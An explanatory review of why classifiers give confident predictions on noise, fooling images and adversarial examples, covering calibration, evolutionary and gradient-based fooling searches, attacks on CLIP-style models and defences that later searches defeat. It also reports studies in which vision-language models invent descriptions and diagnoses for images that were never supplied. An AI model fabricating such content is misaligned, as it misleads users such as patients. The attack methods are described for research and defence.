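# Confident predictions on rubbish and adversarial inputs, and how to decide when to trust a classifier

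## What a classifier's confidence says, and what it means to trust a prediction

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a chest scan. Most classifiers also give a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that is naturally read as the chance that the answer is right. That reading is often roughly correct for inputs much like the ones the developers had in mind. It can fail completely, with confidence near 1, when the input shows nothing on the list, such as a screen of static, or when somebody has deliberately altered a real image to make the classifier err. Some research explains how such predictions come about. Other work looks for evidence beyond the confidence about whether to trust a given prediction. LIME fits a small linear model around one prediction so that a person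 can inspect the reasons for it, and the trust score compares the input with nearby training data.

A modern classifier is a program that learns its rules from labelled examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, usually a neural network (a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable weights), until its outputs match the labels. Much of the research uses the same few image collections. MNIST consists of grey-scale images, 28 by 28 pixels, of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled photographs, but researchers mostly use a subset with 1,000 classes. None of the three has a class for pictures of anything else.

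### From logits to probabilities

The last step of the network's arithmetic yields one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one counts in favour of its class. To turn the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities, developers apply a function called the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write the probability of class k as

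p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a classifier computes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. The classifier predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.67.

The exponential turns modest gaps between logits into lopsided probabilities. With two classes, for example, logits of 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. Only the gaps matter. Subtracting 10 from every logit shrinks each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the logits (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10) produce the same probabilities. The softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which might have indicated a lack of evidence for any class.

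### No room for "none of these"

Dividing by the total also guarantees that the outputs sum to one. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the consequence with a classifier for cats and dogs. A picture containing both animals may produce outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, which looks like indecision even if the network has detected strong features of each. The outputs for a picture of a cactus must also be split between cat and dog. The picture of both animals might produce logits of (8, 8) and the cactus (−8, −8), but the user would see 0.5 and 0.5 both times. If the cactus produced (−3, −6), the user would see 0.95 for cat.

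*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) attributes confident errors on outliers to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, which it says leaves some known class with a high probability. This is slightly overstated, because the constraint doesn't determine how the total is divided among the classes. With K classes, the largest probability only has to be at least 1/K, which is 0.1 for the ten digits and 0.001 for a thousand ImageNet classes. A softmax digit classifier could therefore assign 0.1 to every digit when given static, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) say in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a nearly uniform output like this is desirable. The lack of a class for outliers explains why the classifier cannot reject an input, but whether its highest probability is 0.99 or 0.1 depends on how the logits behave away from the training data, which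 the softmax alone does not determine.

An obvious fix is to add a class for everything else, which Goodfellow and colleagues describe as the traditional approach. The classifier could then give a cactus a high probability of being "other". But that class has to cover everything that is neither a cat nor a dog, and *Unified Classification and Rejection* points out that developers seldom have enough examples of it to train on. Another option is to give each class its own yes-or-no output, without requiring the outputs to sum to one. Every output can then be low for a cactus, though this isn't guaranteed.

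### Calibration and ranking

Even on familiar inputs, a classifier's confidence can be well calibrated but poor at ranking predictions, or the reverse. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Confidence ranks predictions well if the right ones tend to get higher values than the wrong ones, whatever the values are. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random ordering scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

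Take a classifier that makes 100 predictions, at just two levels of confidence.

| Number of predictions | Number right | Original confidence | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The original confidence averages 0.945, but only 70 of the 100 answers are right, so the classifier is badly overconfident. Replacing 0.99 with 0.80 and 0.90 with 0.60 makes it perfectly calibrated. If a person has time to recheck 50 predictions and starts with the least confident, she finds 20 of the 30 errors with either the original or the rescaled numbers. The AUROC is 0.62 in both cases, counting ties as half. A classifier that assigned 0.70 to all 100 predictions would also be perfectly calibrated, but its confidences wouldn't help her choose which predictions to recheck first.

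The usual rescaling method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0), and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Developers choose T using labelled data held out from training, so that the correct labels receive as much probability as possible overall. Because T is positive, the classes stay in the same order for any given input, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

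Temperature scaling works very well for calibration. Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into bands by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the gap from 16.5% to 1.3%. Their networks were overconfident, as neural networks in general were thought to be for some years. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models such as ConvNeXt tend instead to be underconfident on familiar ImageNet pictures. Temperature scaling helped there too, reducing ConvNeXt's gap from 9.4% to 1.6%.

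Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that any rule which maps higher confidence to higher confidence, as in the table, leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Temperature scaling acts on logits, though, and with three or more classes it can swap two inputs. For example, an input with logits (1, 0, −10) has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits (1.8, 0, 0) has 0.75. At T = 2, the first has 0.62 and the second 0.55. With two classes this cannot happen, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with it at every temperature. The effect is small in practice. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but barely moved the ranking closer to a perfect one. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved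 the ranking most, because it adds new information about each input.

The gap between the two properties persists in newer models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models that take both images and text to state their confidence in each judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. But it scored only 8.5 points on the study's measure of how far confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and that was among the better results. Matching averages also doesn't establish calibration, which requires confidence and accuracy to agree at each level of confidence.

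Raw confidence still has some use. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, call it misleading "when viewed in isolation" but use it as the baseline score for detecting errors. Even after calibration, however, higher confidence need not mean a higher chance of being right, as Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) stress in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. They take this as a reason to look for evidence outside the classifier's own scores.

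### Ordinary, rubbish and adversarial inputs

Calibration describes a collection of predictions on inputs from a particular source. If the source changes, the classifier's confidence may no longer match its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues found that on the most heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling left one recent network, EVA, worse calibrated than it had been without correction.

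An ordinary input is one that a person would place in one of the classifier's classes and that nobody has altered to mislead it. Ordinary inputs can be blurry or strange, and classifiers get some of them wrong. A rubbish input is one that a person would place in none of the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues have in mind degenerate inputs such as random noise, but whether an input is rubbish by this definition depends on the classifier's classes. A cactus is rubbish to a classifier of cats and dogs but ordinary to a classifier of plants. A fooling image is a rubbish input that someone found by searching for high confidence in a class.

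Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, define an adversarial example as x + δ, where x is a real input, the change δ stays within some small limit ε, and the classifier's answer for x + δ differs from its answer for x. The limit might be on the largest change in any single pixel, for instance. The definition assumes that the answer for x was right and that the change is too small to alter the correct answer. A person still sees a panda in the altered picture of a panda, so unlike a rubbish input, an adversarial example has a correct class among the classifier's options.

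Karunanayake and colleagues also apply the phrase "natural adversarial example" to a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Nobody had altered the trailer to fool the car, so it seems clearer to call it an ordinary input that the system got wrong.

Researchers often use a broader term, out-of-distribution, for any input from a source unlike the one that supplied the training data. The input may belong to a new class, which Karunanayake and colleagues call a semantic shift, or to a familiar class under changed conditions, which is a covariate shift. Rubbish inputs are semantic shifts, at least for a classifier that saw none in training. A cat photographed through fog is a covariate shift, so it may be out-of-distribution without being rubbish. Adversarial examples also count as covariate shifts under this scheme, and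 they lie closest to the training data. Most detection methods, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), look for new classes, so they may not detect an adversarial example such as a photo of a panda with a few thousand pixels changed by an invisible amount.

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) separates two decisions that people tend to confuse when they talk about "trust". Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, while trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. For example, a hospital decides whether to trust a model when it buys the software, and a doctor decides whether to trust a prediction when treating a patient.

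Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on labelled data they held back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this accuracy cannot establish even whether to trust the model as a whole, because the held-back data may share the flaws of the training data. They mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A classifier that relied on the number would score well on the held-back patients and fail on new ones.

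A model's overall accuracy also doesn't settle whether to trust a single prediction. A model with 99% accuracy may be wrong nearly every time on some rare kind of case. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) observe in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a model with poor overall accuracy can also be reliable on some kinds of case. For example, a credit-scoring model might be right 90% of the time for one group of applicants and 10% of the time for another group of equal size. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, no better than a coin toss, but a loan officer who knew about the pattern could sensibly act on its predictions for the first group.

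*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. For decisions, misplaced trust means relying on a prediction when its reliability doesn't warrant it. This differs from overreliance, which means following an output that is wrong. If a doctor follows a kind of prediction that is right 98 times in 100, and this one happens to be wrong, she has overrelied by this definition, though her trust was reasonable. A user who acts on a classifier's prediction about pure static has misplaced her trust even if the action turns out well.

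According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust in a model is warranted only if making the model less trustworthy would reduce that trust. Trust based on an attractive interface fails this test, because the interface would look the same if the predictions got worse. Trust based only on the confidence number also fails wherever the number stays at 0.99 when the input changes from a photograph to noise.

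Refusing a correct prediction is also an error, so users do not necessarily do better by refusing more often. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode it on 30.5%. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. This means they responded appropriately, by accepting correct advice or overriding wrong advice, on about 64% of trials. They would have reached 75% if they had followed the advice every time.

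## Confident predictions on noise and unrecognizable images

A digit classifier's softmax can spread probability evenly across the digits when the input is static, but many trained networks give nearly all of it to one digit. Researchers have shown this in two ways. Some fed a network random noise and counted how often its confidence was high. Others searched for an unrecognizable image that the network would confidently assign to a class they had chosen beforehand. A successful search doesn't show that the classifier often fails on noise. A network might give low confidence to 999,999 of every million noise images, and a search could still find the remaining one. The failure rate on random noise matters when a fault such as a broken camera could corrupt the input, while the ease of searching matters mostly when someone may try to fool the classifier deliberately.

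### Evolving an image for every class

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran the best-known search for unrecognizable images that networks classify confidently, using two publicly available networks. LeNet classifies MNIST digits with a 0.94% error rate. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its top prediction is wrong for 42.6% of the photographs, which was a respectable error rate at the time.

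The search was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the improvements. The version used, MAP-Elites, stores the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. At each step, it picks a stored image at random, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. If the altered image scores higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs, not its weights, and it doesn't reward images for resembling anything.

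Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, the algorithm starts from random noise and alters the pixel values, of which there are 784 for MNIST and 196,608 for ImageNet. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, using functions such as the sine, which produces repetition, and the bell curve, which produces symmetry. One change to this network can alter the whole picture, so the images tend to have regular patterns. People had already used this encoding on a website, PicBreeder, to breed pictures of recognizable objects, and an ImageNet network often labelled those pictures sensibly. The researchers hoped their search would produce recognizable images too.

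On MNIST, every run with direct encoding produced, for each digit, static that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence, in fewer than 50 generations (rounds of new images). Patterned images reached 99.99% after a few generations. Those for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, but the images didn't look like digits.

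The search was less successful on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations with direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although it reached 99% for 45 classes. For patterned images, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. This is about as high as AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs it classified correctly, which was 86.7%. Its median on all real photographs was 60.3%.

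The patterned images shared features with their classes. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. The search only had to produce features that distinguished a class from the other 999, so it could leave out the rest of the object. Many images repeated a feature, such as the buttons of a remote control. When the researchers removed some of the copies, confidence often dropped a little. They took this as a sign that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall structure, since a network that had learned the structure should be less confident when an image has too many buttons.

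Confidence stayed lowest for ImageNet's many dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be right. AlexNet trained on more pictures of dogs and cats than of other things, so it may have learned them better. The search may also have struggled to find an image that scores high for one spaniel breed and low for other spaniel breeds, which the softmax requires for high confidence.

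Some of the results are also not really rubbish, since the evolved bagel, strawberry and chain-link fence resemble the real things once a person knows the label. The median confidence of 88.11% therefore covers both images that show nothing and images that a person might accept as crude drawings. This objection doesn't apply to the static on MNIST, and it applies less to a third method, in which the researchers used the network's weights to find the small pixel changes that would raise the probability of a class fastest. They repeated such changes and reached 99.99% confidence on ImageNet with mostly unrecognizable images.

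### Other networks, and a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images depend on the quirks of a single network by training pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On ImageNet, both networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them, but both gave it more than 99% confidence for only 6.1%. On MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Agreement was weaker between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, which is still far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes.

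Comparing two networks would therefore catch many fooling images if the attacker had searched against only one, but an attacker who knows about the comparison can search against both. When the researchers evolved images to raise the average confidence of three ImageNet networks, they reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

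They also tried adding a class for fooling images. They evolved patterned images against a network, added them to the training set under a new label, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and then evolved images against that one. On MNIST they repeated this until they had 15 networks, including the original. By the end, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but the search still found new images that fooled the network. The median confidence dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth.

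On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers added a class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has. The retrained network was no worse at classifying real photographs. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the new class was not overrepresented in this way.

The researchers showed the retrained network 70 PicBreeder images, which people had bred to be recognizable, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the encoding rather than the absence of an object. Patterned images differ more from photographs than from handwritten digits, which may be why the method worked on ImageNet and failed on MNIST. If so, the drop to 11.7% is little evidence of how the network would handle rubbish images in another style.

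### Plain random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues replied within weeks that such inputs can be found with almost no searching. They generated 10,000 noise images by drawing each pixel independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gave them to several MNIST classifiers. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Noise images | Errors | Mean confidence on errors |
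|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax, MNIST | 10,000 | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit, MNIST | 10,000 | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 10,000 | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Maxout is a neural network design that was then among the best on these collections. Softmax regression has no intermediate layers and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels, so its errors show that the problem isn't limited to deep networks. In the second row, removing the constraint that probabilities sum to one cut the error rate by about 30 percentage points, but the network still classified most of the noise as digits. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, made no errors.

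These rates depend on the noise. MNIST pixels in these experiments ran from 0 to 1, and about two-thirds of the values in a bell curve with standard deviation 1 fall outside that range, so an image file with ordinary pixel values could not contain such noise. Goodfellow and colleagues expect confidence to grow with the size of the noise, so 98.35% is probably a poor estimate of the rate for static from a faulty scanner.

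The errors also fell into few classes. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's errors on noise were 5s and none were 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were frogs, and none were airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Producing noise that the network classifies as an airplane therefore takes some search, but the search can be short. Goodfellow and colleagues changed all the pixels of a noise image slightly, in a single step chosen to raise the probability of the desired class. On CIFAR-10 this worked on 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. Airplanes were the hardest class at 24.7%, so about four attempts would usually be enough.

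They therefore called the evolutionary search "overkill", and attributed the stripes and symmetry in the evolved images to the encoding, a small pattern-producing network that tends to make them, rather than to anything a classifier needs. Their criticism seems right for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for LeNet supports it.

The case that no search is needed is weaker for ImageNet, and Goodfellow and colleagues allow that a search may be necessary there. The directly encoded images began as noise, and after 20,000 generations their median confidence was only 21.59%. But this median doesn't measure how often AlexNet gives high confidence to unsearched noise, because it is taken over the best image for each of the 1,000 classes. If AlexNet assigned nearly all noise to one class with 99% confidence, the median would hardly change. The two groups also used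 different thresholds, so a confidence of 0.51 counts as an error in one experiment and as a poor result in the other.

A network can classify random noise correctly and still make confident errors on noise that has been deliberately altered. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on noise until its error rate on fresh noise of the same kind was zero, with no loss of accuracy on real digits. A single small change to a noise image, in the right direction, could still produce a confident error. Testing the network only on random noise would have missed this problem.

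### Newer classifiers and nearly blank images

Both groups worked with networks that are more than a decade old. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network that, like AlexNet, scans an image with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. On AlexNet, they got median confidences of 90.8% for patterned images and 25.9% for directly encoded images, close to the original figures.

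The later networks were not consistently better. With the original number of attempts, patterned images reached a median confidence of 51.6% on ResNet-50 and 79.5% on ViT-B/16. Direct encoding reached 28.7% on ResNet-50 but 95.1% on ViT-B/16. The difficulty of evolving static for ImageNet therefore came from AlexNet, and to some extent ResNet-50, rather than from ImageNet itself.

Gupta and colleagues also devised a simpler search called SPOOF. It starts with a black image. At each step it picks one colour value of one pixel at random and replaces it with a random number. It keeps the change if the confidence in the target class rises and undoes it otherwise. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 96.9% on AlexNet, 98.0% on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16. The images were black apart from scattered dots, with between 1.3% and 3.6% of the pixels changed. The mean confidence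 was much lower than the median on the two convolutional networks, at 75.4% on AlexNet and 79.5% on ResNet-50, so the search left a minority of classes with much lower confidence. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.4%, so this happened for hardly any classes.

These images address one objection to the earlier work. An evolved baseball with red stitching arguably contains some evidence of a baseball, but it is hard to say the same of a black rectangle with a few coloured dots. A blank canvas alone was not enough, since the search had to choose the dots. The same search did worst when it started from a canvas of random pixels.

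The researchers then added a class for fooling images to each network, with 10,000 training examples made by the corresponding search, and ran that search again. The table shows median confidence before and after this change.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, 2,000 attempts per class | 90.8% → 84.0% | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 75.4% |
| Direct encoding, 50,000 attempts per class | 99.9% → 99.7% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 99.5% → 99.95% |
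| SPOOF, 50,000 attempts before and 150,000 after | 96.9% → 97.2% | 98.0% → 99.7% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly helped in only one of the nine combinations, ResNet-50 against direct encoding. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful protection, but their experiment does not fully support this. They retrained only the last layer of each network, so the network could draw a new boundary between the features it already computed but could not learn new features. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their whole network for about ten days, and the median for patterned images fell by 76 percentage points. SPOOF also had three times as many attempts after retraining as before, so its row shows that a persistent attacker still succeeds, but not how much retraining slowed the attack.

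The description of ViT-B/16 as arguably the current state of the art is generous, since the network dates from 2020. It was more accurate than AlexNet on photographs but easier to fool with noise, so higher accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to rubbish inputs.

### Images that match a caption

Many current systems don't use a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns each image or caption into an embedding (a list of numbers). A search engine can then rank images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. This similarity isn't a probability, and a photograph and a caption that fits it well typically score about 0.3.

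In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for a single image that matches many captions at once. They repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise whichever caption's score was lowest. In one test, the captions were the titles and painters of ten famous artworks. The real paintings scored around 0.3 with their own titles. The best fooling image scored about 0.54 with all ten, so a search for the *Mona Lisa* would have ranked it above the real painting. An image of random noise scored no more than 0.18.

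In a second test, they made one image to score highly on 25 ImageNet classes, and it outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those classes. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, perhaps because many of those classes are related to the 25. BLIP and SigLIP, newer models of the same type, had the same weakness.

CLIP places image and caption embeddings in separate regions, and one defence shifts them closer together. This cut the share of photographs that the existing fooling image outscored from 99.92% to 3.2%. Freiberger and colleagues then searched for a new image against the altered model and found one that outscored 63.2% of the photographs. As with the network trained on noise, testing only with existing fooling images would have overstated the protection.

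*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as SPOOF, applied much the same search for nearly blank images to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and to DINOv3, which learns from images without captions. The search started from a white canvas and tried 50,000 changes for each of 1,000 targets. For OpenCLIP, each target was a caption such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of an ImageNet class. For DINOv3, it was the average embedding of the real photographs in a class. The search succeeded if the finished image matched its own target better than it matched the other 999.

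It did so for 94.1% of the targets on OpenCLIP after changing 0.29% of the colour values, and for 85.8% on DINOv3 after changing 0.61%. The OpenCLIP images averaged a similarity of 0.33 with their captions, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class and 0.18 for the white canvas.

The study includes controls that many fooling studies lack. When Gupta and colleagues scattered the same number of dots at random, the intended target ranked first 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 targets. When they ran the full search from dense random noise instead of a blank canvas, success also fell to 0.1%. Both results distinguish these models from the maxout networks of 2014, which almost any noise could fool. In OpenCLIP, random noise is unlikely to match a particular caption by chance, but a search from a blank canvas nearly always finds an image that does.

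The images are also fragile. Those made for OpenCLIP almost never worked on DINOv3 (0.6%) or on a version of OpenCLIP with larger patches (1.1%). In a test on 64 targets, saving the image as a JPEG of ordinary quality reduced success on OpenCLIP from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping away a tenth of its width and height reduced it to 4.7%. A website that compresses every upload would stop most of these attacks, unless the attacker included the compression in the search.

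### Questions about images that were never supplied

Models that take images and text and answer in words could in principle reply that there is nothing to classify, which a softmax classifier can't do. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do so when given no image at all. They wrote 200 questions, such as "Identify the bird species in this photograph", in 20 categories and sent them as plain text. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all from 2025 and since superseded.

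Every model tested answered more than 60% of the questions, on average, as if it had been given an image. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and gave an exact count of 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. With an added instruction to rely on the visual evidence, a common phrase in evaluations, most models answered as if they had an image 90% to 100% of the time.

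The scoring somewhat favored the hypothesis. GPT-5 was instructed to check whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other answer counted as a "mirage", even if it gave only general information and didn't describe a picture. The examples leave little doubt that invented descriptions were common, but the exact rates are less certain.

The rates also depended on how people accessed the model. Asadi and colleagues mostly used programming interfaces. The models reported the missing image more often in ordinary chat applications. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage, but this line gives the model false information in addition to the image being missing. The same line appeared in a test that asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent scan or photograph, 200 times for each of five types of medical image. Diagnoses of disease,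 taken together, outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose upload failed might get such an answer if the application tells the model that a file is attached.

Accuracy scores can hide the problem. Four of the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, on average, when the pictures were removed from six standard tests of image and video understanding. Some of that is due to chance, which the calculation doesn't subtract. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get half of them right. The rest of the accuracy presumably comes from clues in the wording, general knowledge and test questions that had leaked into the training data.

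A missing image differs from a rubbish input in the sense used for classifiers, and a model could handle one correctly but not the other. A classifier of photographs can't run without pixels, so its developer has to supply something, even if only a black rectangle. A model that takes text can run on the question alone, even though the question implies that a picture exists. It should ask for the file instead of accepting that implication. If the model does receive an image, but it shows static or a cactus, the model should report that the image doesn't show what the question assumes.

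### A cat in place of a chest X-ray

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran both tests on the same systems. They asked 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. They then repeated the questions under three conditions: with no image, with one fixed image of random noise, and with one fixed photograph of a cat. Five of their systems take images and text: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B, and two medical models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. A sixth takes only the image and works like an ordinary classifier. The researchers did not search for noise or a cat photograph that would fool the systems, so the results apply to accidental bad inputs rather than deliberate attacks.

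Gemma-4-26B performed best, declining every question when there was no image. When shown the cat, it declined 1,599 of the 1,852 questions, nearly always with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". With noise, it declined only 840, or 45%. It was therefore worse at rejecting noise than a missing or obviously wrong image, although none of the three gives any information about the patient's lungs.

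The results for Qwen3-VL-32B show even more clearly that missing and rubbish images are different problems. The model never reported a finding when given noise or the cat, but it answered yes to 30.5% of the questions when given no image. MedGemma-1.5-4B also gave no positive answers for noise or the cat, and it answered yes to 8.1% of the questions when the image was missing.

A "no" about the cat is literally true, because the photograph does not show pneumonia, but a doctor would read it as a statement about the patient, so it is unclear whether to count it as an error. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that their test cannot distinguish a model that recognized a useless image from one that found no sign of disease. Only a refusal like Gemma's shows that the model recognized the problem. LLaVA-Med-7B, by contrast, said "yes" to every question about real X-rays that it answered at all,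 and replacing the X-rays with noise or a cat changed none of its correct answers.

The image-only classifier was the most accurate system on the X-rays, but it was the worst on rubbish among the systems that made real use of the X-rays. It reported the finding in 76.6% of the questions about noise and 84.0% of those about the cat. These percentages rest on less evidence than 1,852 questions would suggest. The classifier has one yes-or-no output per finding, and every question came with the same cat, so its answers repeat one decision per finding many times. Another cat might have produced quite different numbers.

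## Confident mistakes on adversarial examples

Unlike static, adversarial examples have a correct class, which the classifier gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered them in neural networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose that class. On every network they studied, they found a very small change that worked for each image they tried.

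For 64 images given to AlexNet, the typical change per pixel (the root mean square) was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Random changes of the same size as adversarial ones cause almost no extra errors. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had different layer sizes, while C had the same design as A but learned from the other half. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. The table shows their errors on digits altered to fool A and on digits with random noise.

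| Change to the test digits | Typical change per pixel | Errors, A | Errors, B | Errors, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change found that fools A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

In another of their tests, noise ten times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but about half were still classified correctly.

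Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. This would explain why adding random noise to an image doesn't produce them, but not why images made to fool one classifier often fool another, or why changing the images further in the same direction fools both more often.

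Their study reports how often the networks erred, but not how confident they were. A search for the smallest change tends to stop soon after the answer flips, when the two leading classes have similar probabilities, so it isn't a good test of how confident a mistake can be.

### How many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, which starts with a classifier that has no intermediate layers. Suppose it separates 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the results and a constant, and treats the total z as the logit for "7". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into the probability that the image is a 7.

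Now suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the logit as much as possible, she adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Every change then pushes the logit upwards. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, is m, the logit rises by

ε × m × n

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, each pixel contributes 0.005 on average, and together they contribute 3.92. If the classifier gave a picture of a 3 a logit of −2, its probability of being a 7 was 0.12. The altered picture has a logit of 1.92 and a probability of 0.87, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. (The real shift would be somewhat smaller if the attacker had to keep to valid images, because a black pixel can't get darker.)

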